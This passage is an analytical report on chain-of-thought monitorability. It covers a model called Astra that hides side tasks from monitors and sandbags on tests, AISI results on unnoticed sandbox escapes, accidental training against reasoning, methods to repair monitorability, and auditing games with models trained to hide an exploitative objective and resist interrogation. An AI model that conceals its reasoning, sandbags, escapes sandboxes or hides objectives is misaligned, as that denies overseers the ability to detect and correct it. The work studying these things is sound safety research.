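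Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models nobody can monitor. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. OpenAI did dispute the report, however, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, called the clarification great news and judged the increase in opaque serial depth minor.

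A twofold increase in depth is modest, about what Sheffield and colleagues would expect from ordinary scaling in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra. OpenAI could have reached the same depth without looping by stacking more layers.

But outsiders can't check the figure, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture and Pachocki didn't explain how he counted. If Astra's loops share stored activations, a count that stops at a single token would miss most of the depth. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

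### How OpenAI scores monitorability

Monitors are usually language models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews the actions and reasoning of another. OpenAI varies what the monitor can see. A CoT-only monitor gets the inputs and the chain of thought, an action-only monitor gets the inputs, outputs and tool use, and a full-context monitor gets all of these. OpenAI uses full-context monitors on Astra in production.

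To score a monitor, *Monitoring Monitorability* introduced a metric called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent runs that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing. Flagging runs by coin flip scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be misleading because misbehaviour is rare. If one run in a hundred is bad, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

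The tests come in three kinds. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must determine whether the change affected the answer. A process test uses a problem with only a few routes to the solution, and the monitor must identify which one the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor must determine whether the final output has some property, such as code that cheats on its own tests. OpenAI has released datasets and code for many of these tests. It also later added full results for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to their system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model, so readers can compare Astra with these earlier models.

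These scores depend on the monitor as well as the model, and they record only what the model happened to reveal during the test. OpenAI therefore also tracks no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. It can express no-CoT capability as a time horizon, roughly how long a skilled person would need for the hardest problems the model can solve without a chain of thought. CoT controllability is the share of chains of thought in which the model follows an instruction about how to reason. The test suite, CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction, such as to avoid certain keywords, use only lowercase letters, or add a given word to every sentence.

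### Astra against Sol

In the system card for Astra, OpenAI reports a steep rise in controllability. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Monitors also caught less. Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, and giving the monitor more text did not close the gap. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". The drop was concentrated in tests that involved destructive actions, sabotage or health questions, and on some tests Astra was almost as easy to monitor as Sol. Monitors that saw only actions did slightly better on Astra than on Sol.

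OpenAI also found, as quoted in Gizmodo, that merely telling Astra about a chain-of-thought monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately when it was attempting something harmful. The shorter reasoning occasionally got past the monitor.

OpenAI then tried to get Astra to evade its monitors by giving it an ordinary task and a secret side task and telling it not to get caught. In one version with step-by-step guidance, Astra completed the side task almost every time and usually kept it out of its written reasoning, though concealment began to fail once the reasoning reached about 10,000 tokens. Monitors with access to its actions still caught most of these attempts. Monitoring worked less well against sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Astra could sandbag on instruction without alerting monitors built to detect it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably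 could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

Astra failed to hide its work on a side task when the task was a maths problem it could not solve without writing out its reasoning. A full-context monitor told to look for irrelevant maths found the working every time. OpenAI inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require a chain of thought.

The maths test shows that Astra can't hide a long calculation, which is reassuring, but it doesn't show that Astra can't hide a harmful plan. In the test, Astra had to hide the calculation itself, so any useful working gave it away. Much of the working for a harmful plan can look innocent, such as a list of file locations or a schedule of when a server is idle. A model could write all of this down and leave out only the purpose, and hiding that may take very little computation.

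OpenAI responded by running misalignment monitoring on all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment, which takes significant computing power. It regards the model's own alignment as the main safeguard and monitoring as an additional layer.

### Greater capability as an explanation

OpenAI's researchers attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. Tomek Korbak, who was investigating it for the company, said that neither direct training pressure on the reasoning nor changes to the architecture were responsible. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three causes:

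- Models now work in complex environments, where their reasoning blends with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between text that training shapes and text that it leaves alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write nothing.

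The first cause depends more on how OpenAI trains its models than on how capable they are, so "capability" is a loose label for the whole list.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) also doubts that looping is the cause, arguing that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less of its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable. The jump in ability from Sol to Astra was large on some tests. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of logic puzzles and generalisation, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8%.

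This is a good explanation of why Astra writes less, but monitors also did worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths. Comparing by length isn't perfectly fair, since the problems on which Astra writes 2,000 tokens are probably harder than the ones on which Sol does. Even so, shorter reasoning can't fully explain why Astra was harder to monitor.

Capability alone also doesn't explain how well Google's models control their chains of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reported in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro, by then an old model, still had stronger control over its chain of thought than any current model. Even weaker Gemini models scored higher than OpenAI's. Google's training must have contributed, although one commenter on the post warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an outlier in other respects too.

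### OpenAI's study of four causes

OpenAI's 10 November study covers models in general, not just Astra. It links changes in no-CoT capability and CoT controllability to four causes.

| Cause | Measure affected | When the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity in the base model | No-CoT capability rises | Pretraining |
| Some architectural changes | No-CoT capability rises | Usually before training |
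| RL | Controllability can rise | Post-training |
| Model-generated data | Controllability can rise | Whenever such data enters training |

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The company calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, and it has so far relied on chains of thought for much of that monitorability.

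The table separates silent reasoning from control over written reasoning, two problems that were conflated in the public argument about Astra. Looping could have contributed to Astra's ability to solve problems without a written chain of thought, but these results don't suggest that it caused the rise in controllability from 16.1% to 60.9%.

The study also shows why OpenAI's reassurance in September should not extend to later models. Korbak said that architecture did not cause Astra's decline, while the study found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. Both can be true if Astra has few loops, but a developer who added more loops could not rely on Korbak's statement.

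Both measures are only proxies, since a model may not use the abilities they record. In the controllability test, a user tells the model exactly what to leave out. A model with a harmful aim would have to decide for itself to hide that aim, guess what the monitor looks for, and keep hiding it throughout a long task. Following an instruction to avoid capital letters may draw on quite different skills. In its March paper, OpenAI said that the ideal test would check whether models that pursue misaligned goals of their own accord could evade monitoring.

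A model might also score low on both proxies and still write misleading reasoning, for instance because training rewarded reasoning that looked harmless. For Astra, though, the proxies correctly indicated a problem. Both rose, and the direct monitoring scores fell.

### Why RL lowered controllability in March and raised it in November

The March paper tested 13 reasoning models and found that the frontier models obeyed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. Automatic prompt optimisation raised compliance with the instructions it was trained on, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

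Larger models had somewhat better control over their chain of thought, but longer reasoning and RL were both associated with less control. During an RL run that OpenAI tracked on OLMo-3-7B, a small open model that learned only from maths problems, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI's earlier paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, was just as reassuring. It found that RL at the scale of the time had not materially reduced monitorability.

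Korbak found that controllability rose during Astra's RL training, which had not happened with earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had acknowledged in March that it didn't know why controllability was low.

The most likely reason for the difference is what the models practised in training. Maths problems reward a model for correct answers but not for following instructions on style, so that skill can fade. Astra trained in environments with tools, messages and supervision, where success often depends on following detailed instructions and controlling what it writes. That skill may have carried over to its reasoning. This is a conjecture, but it fits the first cause Pachocki gives and Xiong and colleagues' finding that monitorability itself depends on training data.

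Pretraining data may also have made Astra harder to monitor. The internet now contains many descriptions of AI companies reading chains of thought, including details of what the monitors look for, and a model trained on these has less to work out about how it is monitored. OpenAI did not address this in its September explanation.

If data is the main cause of higher controllability, developers can test for it during post-training and redo that stage with a different mix of tasks if the result is bad.

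### Better prediction means more silent reasoning

No-CoT capability is harder to undo because it grows out of pretraining. People often write down a result without the working, so to predict the number that follows "17 times 24 is", a model has to multiply within one forward pass. If it can't, it might give the right number a probability of 1%, for a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 on that token. If it learns to multiply and gives a probability of 90%, the loss is only about 0.1. Pretraining therefore rewards silent calculation wherever the text leaves out the working.

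According to draganover, architectural changes such as looping can raise no-CoT capability further, on top of the correlation with perplexity. In the same post, draganover asks all frontier developers to publish how perplexity relates to no-CoT time horizons in their models, as OpenAI has done.

If Astra is on the trend rather than above it, better prediction explains its silent reasoning and looping explains almost nothing. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which makes Astra look more ordinary because an unusual model pulls the line towards itself. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) reports that draganover refitted the line without Astra and found the model about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. Barlark is a satirical site written by an AI model, so this number deserves little weight until someone confirms it. It is still plausible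 that Astra is above the trend, because AISI's tests also found that it had moved well ahead of earlier models.

A gap above the trend would be consistent with looping, since extra passes give the model more steps before each token. It would not prove that looping caused the gap, because RL might teach a model to use its existing layers better, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data.

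The link with perplexity also suggests a requirement that a developer could set in advance, a cap on perplexity. OpenAI has proposed such a cap to slow AI development, using perplexity as a proxy for capability. Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from given, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

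This trade-off could be attractive for monitoring. Models would keep improving through post-training and longer written reasoning, which people can read, while one source of silent reasoning stayed fixed. But Ivanov measured overall capability with written reasoning allowed, so we can't tell from the estimate whether no-CoT capability would also keep rising under a cap. A looped architecture might raise no-CoT capability anyway.

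### AISI's results across developers

On 2 December, Taylor and colleagues at AISI published a study that extends the evidence beyond OpenAI. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the study's main figures.

Without writing out any working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was an estimated 6 minutes. AISI's earlier assessment, for Astra's system card, had put Astra at about 30 minutes, which is still five times the previous limit. AISI warned then that the result might be inflated because Astra could have seen the problems in training. It also had little time for testing and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

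Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, much as Astra did in OpenAI's side-task tests. AISI has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

Another experiment tested whether models could break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not disclose, reached 32%.

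The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Counting all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The monitor in this experiment never read any written reasoning, so the results apply only to action monitoring, which many people hoped after Astra would make up for weaker chains of thought. OpenAI found that action-only monitors did slightly better on Astra than on Sol, while AISI found that they did worse on Mythos 5.2 than on earlier models. These results can both be right because the tests were different, but a developer can't assume that one source of evidence will stay reliable when another fails. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

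### What a limit on depth could have protected

No single cause explains everything that changed between Sol and Astra. Better pretraining accounts for a steady rise in silent reasoning across several generations of models. Astra's jump was large enough to suggest that something else contributed, and looping plausibly caused part of it. The rise in controllability most likely came from RL and training data, perhaps helped by general capability. One would expect a stronger model to reason more briefly, but not to shorten its reasoning in response to a monitor.

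OpenAI could narrow down the cause by training two models on the same data to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, and comparing their capability without chain of thought. If the looped model did no better, that would be strong evidence that the architecture was not the cause. The models could be much smaller than Astra, although a negative result at small scale would be less convincing.

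If OpenAI had decided before training that no model could be more than twice as deep as GPT-4, then by Pachocki's account Astra would have met this requirement, and it would have been just as hard to monitor.

The limit would still have been useful. It would have ruled out the model that Greenblatt feared, which loops hundreds of times or passes hidden states along indefinitely. It would also have prevented a model, however capable, from doing a task entirely in its activations if the task needed more consecutive steps than the architecture allows. In OpenAI's tests, the maths problems that Astra could not solve silently were the ones that monitors always caught.

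Even under a depth limit, training can increase how much a model does with the same number of layers. The model memorises intermediate results, recognises a type of problem at once, and does in parallel what it used to do in sequence. It can then solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, even though the architecture stays the same. A depth limit also doesn't stop a model from tailoring what it writes to the monitor.

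Nobody can calculate a model's capability without chain of thought, or its controllability, from its design, so a developer would have to set thresholds for both in advance and test checkpoints against them during training. OpenAI states in Astra's system card that it will not let monitoring degrade further beyond a limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't give the limit.

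A model that crossed the controllability threshold might be repairable. Bakker and Anwar tried their extra training stage on both ordinary and deliberately degraded models, and monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the reasoning. Nobody has shown a comparable repair for no-CoT capability. That capability comes with the base model, so OpenAI would have had to decide before pretraining Astra how much of it to accept.

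## What happens when training rewards shape the written reasoning

Damage that RL does to the chain of thought should be among the easier kinds to repair, because a developer can rerun RL from a saved checkpoint. Researchers have repaired some of it in experiments. The damage is harder to notice than to repair. Two leading developers have accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to graders, and one did so across several models before it found the error.

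### How a reward reaches the text

In a typical RL step, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes every token of the better attempts more likely and every token of the worse ones less likely. These tokens include the chain of thought, even if the grader saw only the answer.

If the grader used in training is given only the answer, the reasoning affects the reward only through that answer, so leaving out an incriminating thought does not in itself raise the reward. OpenAI describes this kind of training as a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer.

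When a grader also reads the reasoning, training can change what the model writes there. Suppose a model cheats on the tests for a coding task in two attempts and earns 1 point each time for passing. In one attempt it writes that it is going to cheat, and a monitor deducts half a point, leaving 0.5. Training then favours the attempt that cheated without mentioning it. An honest attempt that failed the tests would score 0, less than either. Bakker and Anwar recount a 2025 finding by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI that penalising bad thoughts can remove them from the text while the bad behaviour continues.

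A reward can also affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. If a grader rewards answers for sounding harmless, the reasoning can start to sound harmless too, even if no grader read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also describes slower ways this can happen. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and let it affect their ratings, which then train an automatic grader. Developers may also use a monitor to find and fix tasks that reward cheating. Over several training runs, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind the monitor missed.

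Length penalties affect the text more bluntly. Developers use them because every token of reasoning costs money. Bakker and Anwar used a penalty that applies only when all of the model's attempts at a question are correct. Attempts up to the median length earn the full point, and longer ones earn:

reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

If four correct attempts are 400, 600, 1,000 and 1,400 tokens long, the median is 800 and the rewards are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0. The formula penalizes extra length whether it comes from padding or an essential step. After 200 training steps with this penalty, the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a 0-to-4 scale that combines how complete the reasoning is with how easily a person can follow it.

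### When a reward on the text does damage

In earlier experiments, some models learned to hide their reasoning under training pressure, while others kept reasoning openly. Much of the difference seems to depend on how the reward on the text relates to the reward on the outcome. The first determines which words the model writes, and the second determines what it has to work out.

| Relation | What it means | Small example | Predicted effect |
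|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the work that earns the outcome reward | The tests have a loophole, and a monitor penalises any mention of cheating | Monitorability falls |
| Independent | Some text scores well and also describes the work accurately | The model earns points for reasoning in capital letters | Little change |
| Aligned | Text that scores well leads the model to better outcomes | The model earns points for each valid step in a calculation | Monitorability holds or improves |

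Rewarding a model for reasoning in capital letters should do no harm, because the reasoning can still reveal a plan to cheat.

Researchers tested these predictions in two settings. In one, models did a task that involved putting a backdoor into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, models followed a sequence of coin flips and reported the final state, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The researchers tried different pairs of rewards, using both full RL and a version in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were independent or aligned. A length penalty in the coin task counted as a conflict because it pushed the model to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret with certainty.

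Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise. Models have a strong tendency to reason openly, and overcoming it takes a lot of pressure. This may be why some earlier experiments found no damage.

A developer can sort rewards into these categories before training, so the distinction is useful for setting requirements. But to sort them correctly, the developer has to know how the model will earn the outcome reward. A penalty for writing about cheating is harmless if the tests have no loophole, but it conflicts with the outcome reward once the model finds one. Developers often learn about loopholes only during training, so they are likely to misclassify rewards on the tasks where they most need a monitor. The predictions also apply only to reasoning that the model does in the text, and don't cover a model that can do the same work in its activations.

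The distinction may help explain conflicting evidence about length. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model on maths with limits of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens per response, and its average monitorability scores (g-mean²) were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.29 respectively. The tightest limit gave the most monitorable reasoning, whereas Bakker and Anwar's length penalty made reasoning less monitorable. This may be because a fixed limit with enough room for every necessary step is independent of the outcome reward, while a penalty that always favours the shorter attempt eventually removes steps that a reader needs. The two teams also measured monitorability differently, so the comparison is loose.

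### What happens when only the answer counts

Xiong and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that RL can improve reasoning by accident. They trained two small models for 800 steps on different kinds of data and graded only the correctness and format of the answers. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps, when training on instruction-following tasks raised g-mean² by 0.17, compared with 0.11 for maths and 0.06 for science. Over the next 500 steps, the models trained on maths fell 0.04 from their earlier peak, while those trained on a mixture of all the data gained another 0.09.

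The difficulty of the training problems also affected the model's average score, which was 0.39 after training on problems it usually got right and 0.21 after training on problems it usually got wrong.

A developer can still get some of this benefit late in training. Models trained on everything except instruction-following tasks reached peak scores of 0.54 and 0.42. When Xiong and colleagues followed 600 steps of this training with 600 steps of instruction-following, the peaks were 0.64 and 0.57. But if practice at following instructions also helped GPT-6 Astra control its chain of thought, the same data could make reasoning both more informative by default and easier to manipulate on demand, though nobody has tested the two effects together.

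Xiong and colleagues warn that some of the improvement could be a "false sense of monitorability". In most of their tests, they added a hint to the prompt. As scores rose, the models tended to attend more to the prompt and less to the reasoning when answering. A model could do well on these tests by reading its prompt closely, even if its reasoning had little influence on its answer. The team also changed the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. The results agreed well with the hint tests for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

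There is less evidence from frontier models. *Monitoring Monitorability* followed two large RL runs at OpenAI, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability scores rose at the start of both runs and then mostly levelled off, but they dropped considerably in the middle of the Codex Max run, which a test only at the end would have missed. The scores largely tracked how much reasoning the models wrote.

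### Pressure that developers apply, by accident or on purpose

Many developers avoid grading the reasoning directly, but a rule against doing so works only if the training code implements it correctly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

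Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones contain none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the same inspection would succeed only about 1% of the time. Redwood also suggests an automated test, in which the developer changes only the reasoning in a finished attempt and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

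Ryan Greenblatt guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects indirect pressure, because Anthropic's models don't clearly separate their reasoning from their answers and sometimes think in the answer itself.

OpenAI found similar errors when it scanned its past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that the errors probably had no substantial effect, because seeing the reasoning did not measurably change the grader's scores and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, saying that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern.

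The review describes how harm could still have gone unnoticed. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, which would be 15 attempts in every million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals, and neither of OpenAI's checks would detect the change. The review tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the errors taught the affected models to suppress such statements. The small number of attempts doesn't rule this out, because frontier runs are so large that a tiny fraction of one may still involve more RL than most published experiments.

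*Monitoring Monitorability* shows how narrow the damage can be. OpenAI researchers deliberately rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning shrank, sometimes to a single filler word such as "Weasel", and the tests easily detected the change. In another run, the researchers penalised any mention of three specific topics, including cheating on rewards. Only one of the 13 evaluations got worse, perhaps because those topics rarely came up in training. Penalising a few specific topics may therefore do only limited damage, but a test suite without that one evaluation would have missed it.

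Developers of open-weight models have disclosed direct pressure that they applied on purpose. Their reports on models from 2025 show a range of practices:

- DeepSeek filtered the example reasoning for R1 to make it readable, rewarded the model for reasoning in one language, and later let a harmlessness grader read the reasoning along with the answer.
- MiniMax trained the reasoning of M1 heavily against a grader that favoured long text. The model exploited this, and MiniMax had to recalibrate the grader repeatedly.
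- Moonshot penalised length so strongly in Kimi K2 that the model reasons for at most a paragraph.
- Alibaba removed examples from Qwen3's training data if the reasoning was incomprehensible, relied on guesswork or contradicted the answer. It did not say whether later graders saw the reasoning.

The reports on GLM-4.5 and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron also leave it unclear what the graders saw. DeepSeek's language reward looks independent of the outcome reward, since a model can describe a bad plan in any language. Its harmlessness grader is more worrying, because it could conflict with the outcome reward wherever harmful reasoning helps the model succeed. Filtering training examples also puts pressure on the written reasoning. If a filter removes examples where a model admits to cheating but keeps those where it cheats silently, the next model learns to be silent about cheating before RL begins.

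Damage can also pass from one model to the next when the new model trains on text that older models wrote. Redwood Research warns that the new model may inherit reasoning habits that an earlier error created. Rerunning RL on the new model would not remove a habit already in its starting data.

### Training that restores monitorability

Bakker and Anwar add a training stage that increases the conditional mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. This quantity measures how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. The method needs no examples of misbehaviour and no monitor, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade.

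The model first answers the same prompt several times. The training program then calculates how likely each output would have been after each of the chains of thought, and rewards attempt *i* as follows:

*r*ᵢ = (1 / length of output *i*) × [ln P(output *i* given its own reasoning) − ln (average P(output *i*) over all the chains of thought)]

Suppose a model makes four attempts, and one gives a one-token answer. That answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of reasoning and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.25) ≈ 1.16. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reasoning would contain no information about it and the reward would be 0.

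Bakker and Anwar make this harder to exploit in two ways. They cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the chains of thought, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could develop a private code that is very informative to itself but useless to a reader, such as writing about the weather whenever it is about to choose option B.

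On the three deliberately damaged models, the method had these results:

| Source of the damage | Model and task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A length penalty | GPT-OSS-120B on science questions | Score down from 3.79 to 3.48 | 56% of the loss recovered, with 80% of the token savings kept |
| Training against a monitor | Qwen2.5-7B on coding tasks | Monitor catches 1.4% of cheating | Monitor catches 37.4% |
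| Synthetic documents about concealment and monitoring | GPT-OSS-120B in customer support | Monitor catches 39.5% of deception | Monitor catches 93.1% |

The repair also made the models misbehave less. The coding model's cheating fell from 86.3% of its attempts to 26.6%, and the share of tasks it solved correctly rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The support model's denials of known product defects fell from 55.6% of the relevant conversations to 24.5%. Combined with the monitors' results, these rates imply that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all coding attempts to 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% of the relevant conversations to 2%.

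This is a large improvement, but the repaired coding model still hid most of its remaining cheating. The compressed model recovered 42% of its loss on a broader set of questions but only 24% on competition maths, so the repair transferred unevenly to tasks outside its training data.

### Telling whether a repair is real

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) showed in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that some mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. More informative reasoning doesn't always help a monitor, because the information may be in a form the monitor can't use.

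Bakker and Anwar looked for ways their results could be misleading. They rewarded one copy of the damaged coding model only for writing more. Its reasoning became about as long as the repaired model's, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. But for the compressed model, rewarding length worked nearly as well as the new method. Much of that model's repair may therefore just be putting text back.

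Removing any copies of the final answer from the reasoning hardly changed the scores. Judges from three AI companies all found improvement in the compressed model. On science questions, once length was accounted for, the repair did not make the model meaningfully better at controlling its reasoning when told to. A real increase in this ability would have been a warning that the model was learning to produce reasoning for show.

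The most important check is whether the model uses the reasoning it writes. Bakker and Anwar tested this by cutting chains of thought short and measuring how much the likely outcome changed. After the repair, reasoning had more influence on the outcome in the coding and customer-support models. In the safety tests on undamaged models, the reasoning became a better predictor of unsafe answers, but its measured influence did not increase.

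Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the gains would last through further training or hold up against a model that actively tries to evade monitoring. They also haven't extended the method to long tasks with many steps, where monitoring matters most. Outsiders can run some checks with the OpenAI datasets that Guan, Wang and colleagues released in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), but a developer who used these datasets to guide a repair would need different ones to confirm that the repair worked.

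### What to settle before RL starts

A developer has to decide before RL which graders may have access to the reasoning, and test that the training code enforces this. The test takes little effort, and without it an error may reach several models before anyone finds it. The developer should also decide in advance how strong any length penalty will be and when to test monitorability during the run.

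The plan needn't ban all rewards based on the written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that grading the reasoning might improve a model's alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. A developer who wants to make this trade can state in advance how much loss is acceptable, then measure the loss by comparing the model with a copy saved before the grading began.

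The developer also needs that copy to judge a repair. Bakker and Anwar calculate recovery as the improvement since the damage divided by the original loss, and the original loss is unknown without the undamaged model's score. The copy also lets the developer abandon the damaged model and resume from the earlier one.

Other decisions can wait. If tests show that the reasoning has become less informative, a developer can add instruction-following data late in RL or a repair stage after RL.

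Rare admissions are the hardest to restore. If a model mentioned a hidden goal once in a thousand attempts and training removed those mentions, its silence would look the same as that of a model with no such goal. Bakker and Anwar's method might not bring the admission back, because it rewards reasoning for predicting the output, and mentioning a goal that the model is not yet acting on wouldn't help predict the output.

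## The data, checkpoints and logs that a later audit needs

A developer can compare a damaged model with its undamaged copy only if somebody saved the copy. Other parts of an audit also depend on what the developer kept. Tests on a finished model can establish what it does, but they can't reliably establish which data or reward taught it to do that, when in training the behaviour appeared, or whether the model had already seen the test questions. The evidence for these is in the training data, checkpoints and logs, and much of it can't be recreated if someone deletes it.

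| Record | What it should include | What an auditor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text as the model saw it, its order and sources, and what the filters removed | The origin of a behaviour, and a firm answer about test material |
| Checkpoints | Weights from the end of each stage and at intervals within it | The date of a behaviour, and a starting point for retraining |
| Reward definitions | Grader code and instructions, and the version of any model that gave scores | Whether training encouraged the behaviour |
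| RL transcripts | The model's attempts, their scores and what the grader saw | Rare early signs of a behaviour, and evidence of grader errors |

Filtering decisions are easy to overlook, but nothing in a filtered dataset shows what the filter took out.

### An auditing game with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during RL. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or needless decimal places. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and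 hide that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had only an API, which let it send prompts and read the answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) contrast that team's failure with the success of auditors who had both the model's weights and its training data.

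This is weak evidence that the training data made the difference. Access to the weights could also explain the success, and even if access made no difference, the API team had a one-in-four chance of being the one team of the four that failed. The data was also unusually revealing because it contained documents that described the biases outright, which is rare in real training data.

The data did help one audit in the game in a less obvious way. The researchers had used the synthetic documents to train the audit's sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into more readable features. In the replication, a standard autoencoder without that training also had a feature that was active when the model exploited the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether that feature would have led a team to the objective.

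The replication provides better evidence for keeping checkpoints. Its last training stage taught the model to resist interrogation. An automated interrogator readily got confessions from versions saved before that stage but almost none from the finished model, even when the interrogator already knew the hidden objective. An auditor with one of the earlier checkpoints could have found the objective by asking.

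### Later comparisons of access

*AuditBench* tests auditing tools on a larger scale, using 56 models that combine 14 hidden behaviours with four training recipes. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best tool, which made a model continue many different pieces of text and didn't use its activations. Average success across all the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest recipe to 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that used activations helped with some recipes and made results worse with others, so an auditor who knows how a developer trained a model has a better idea of which tools to trust.

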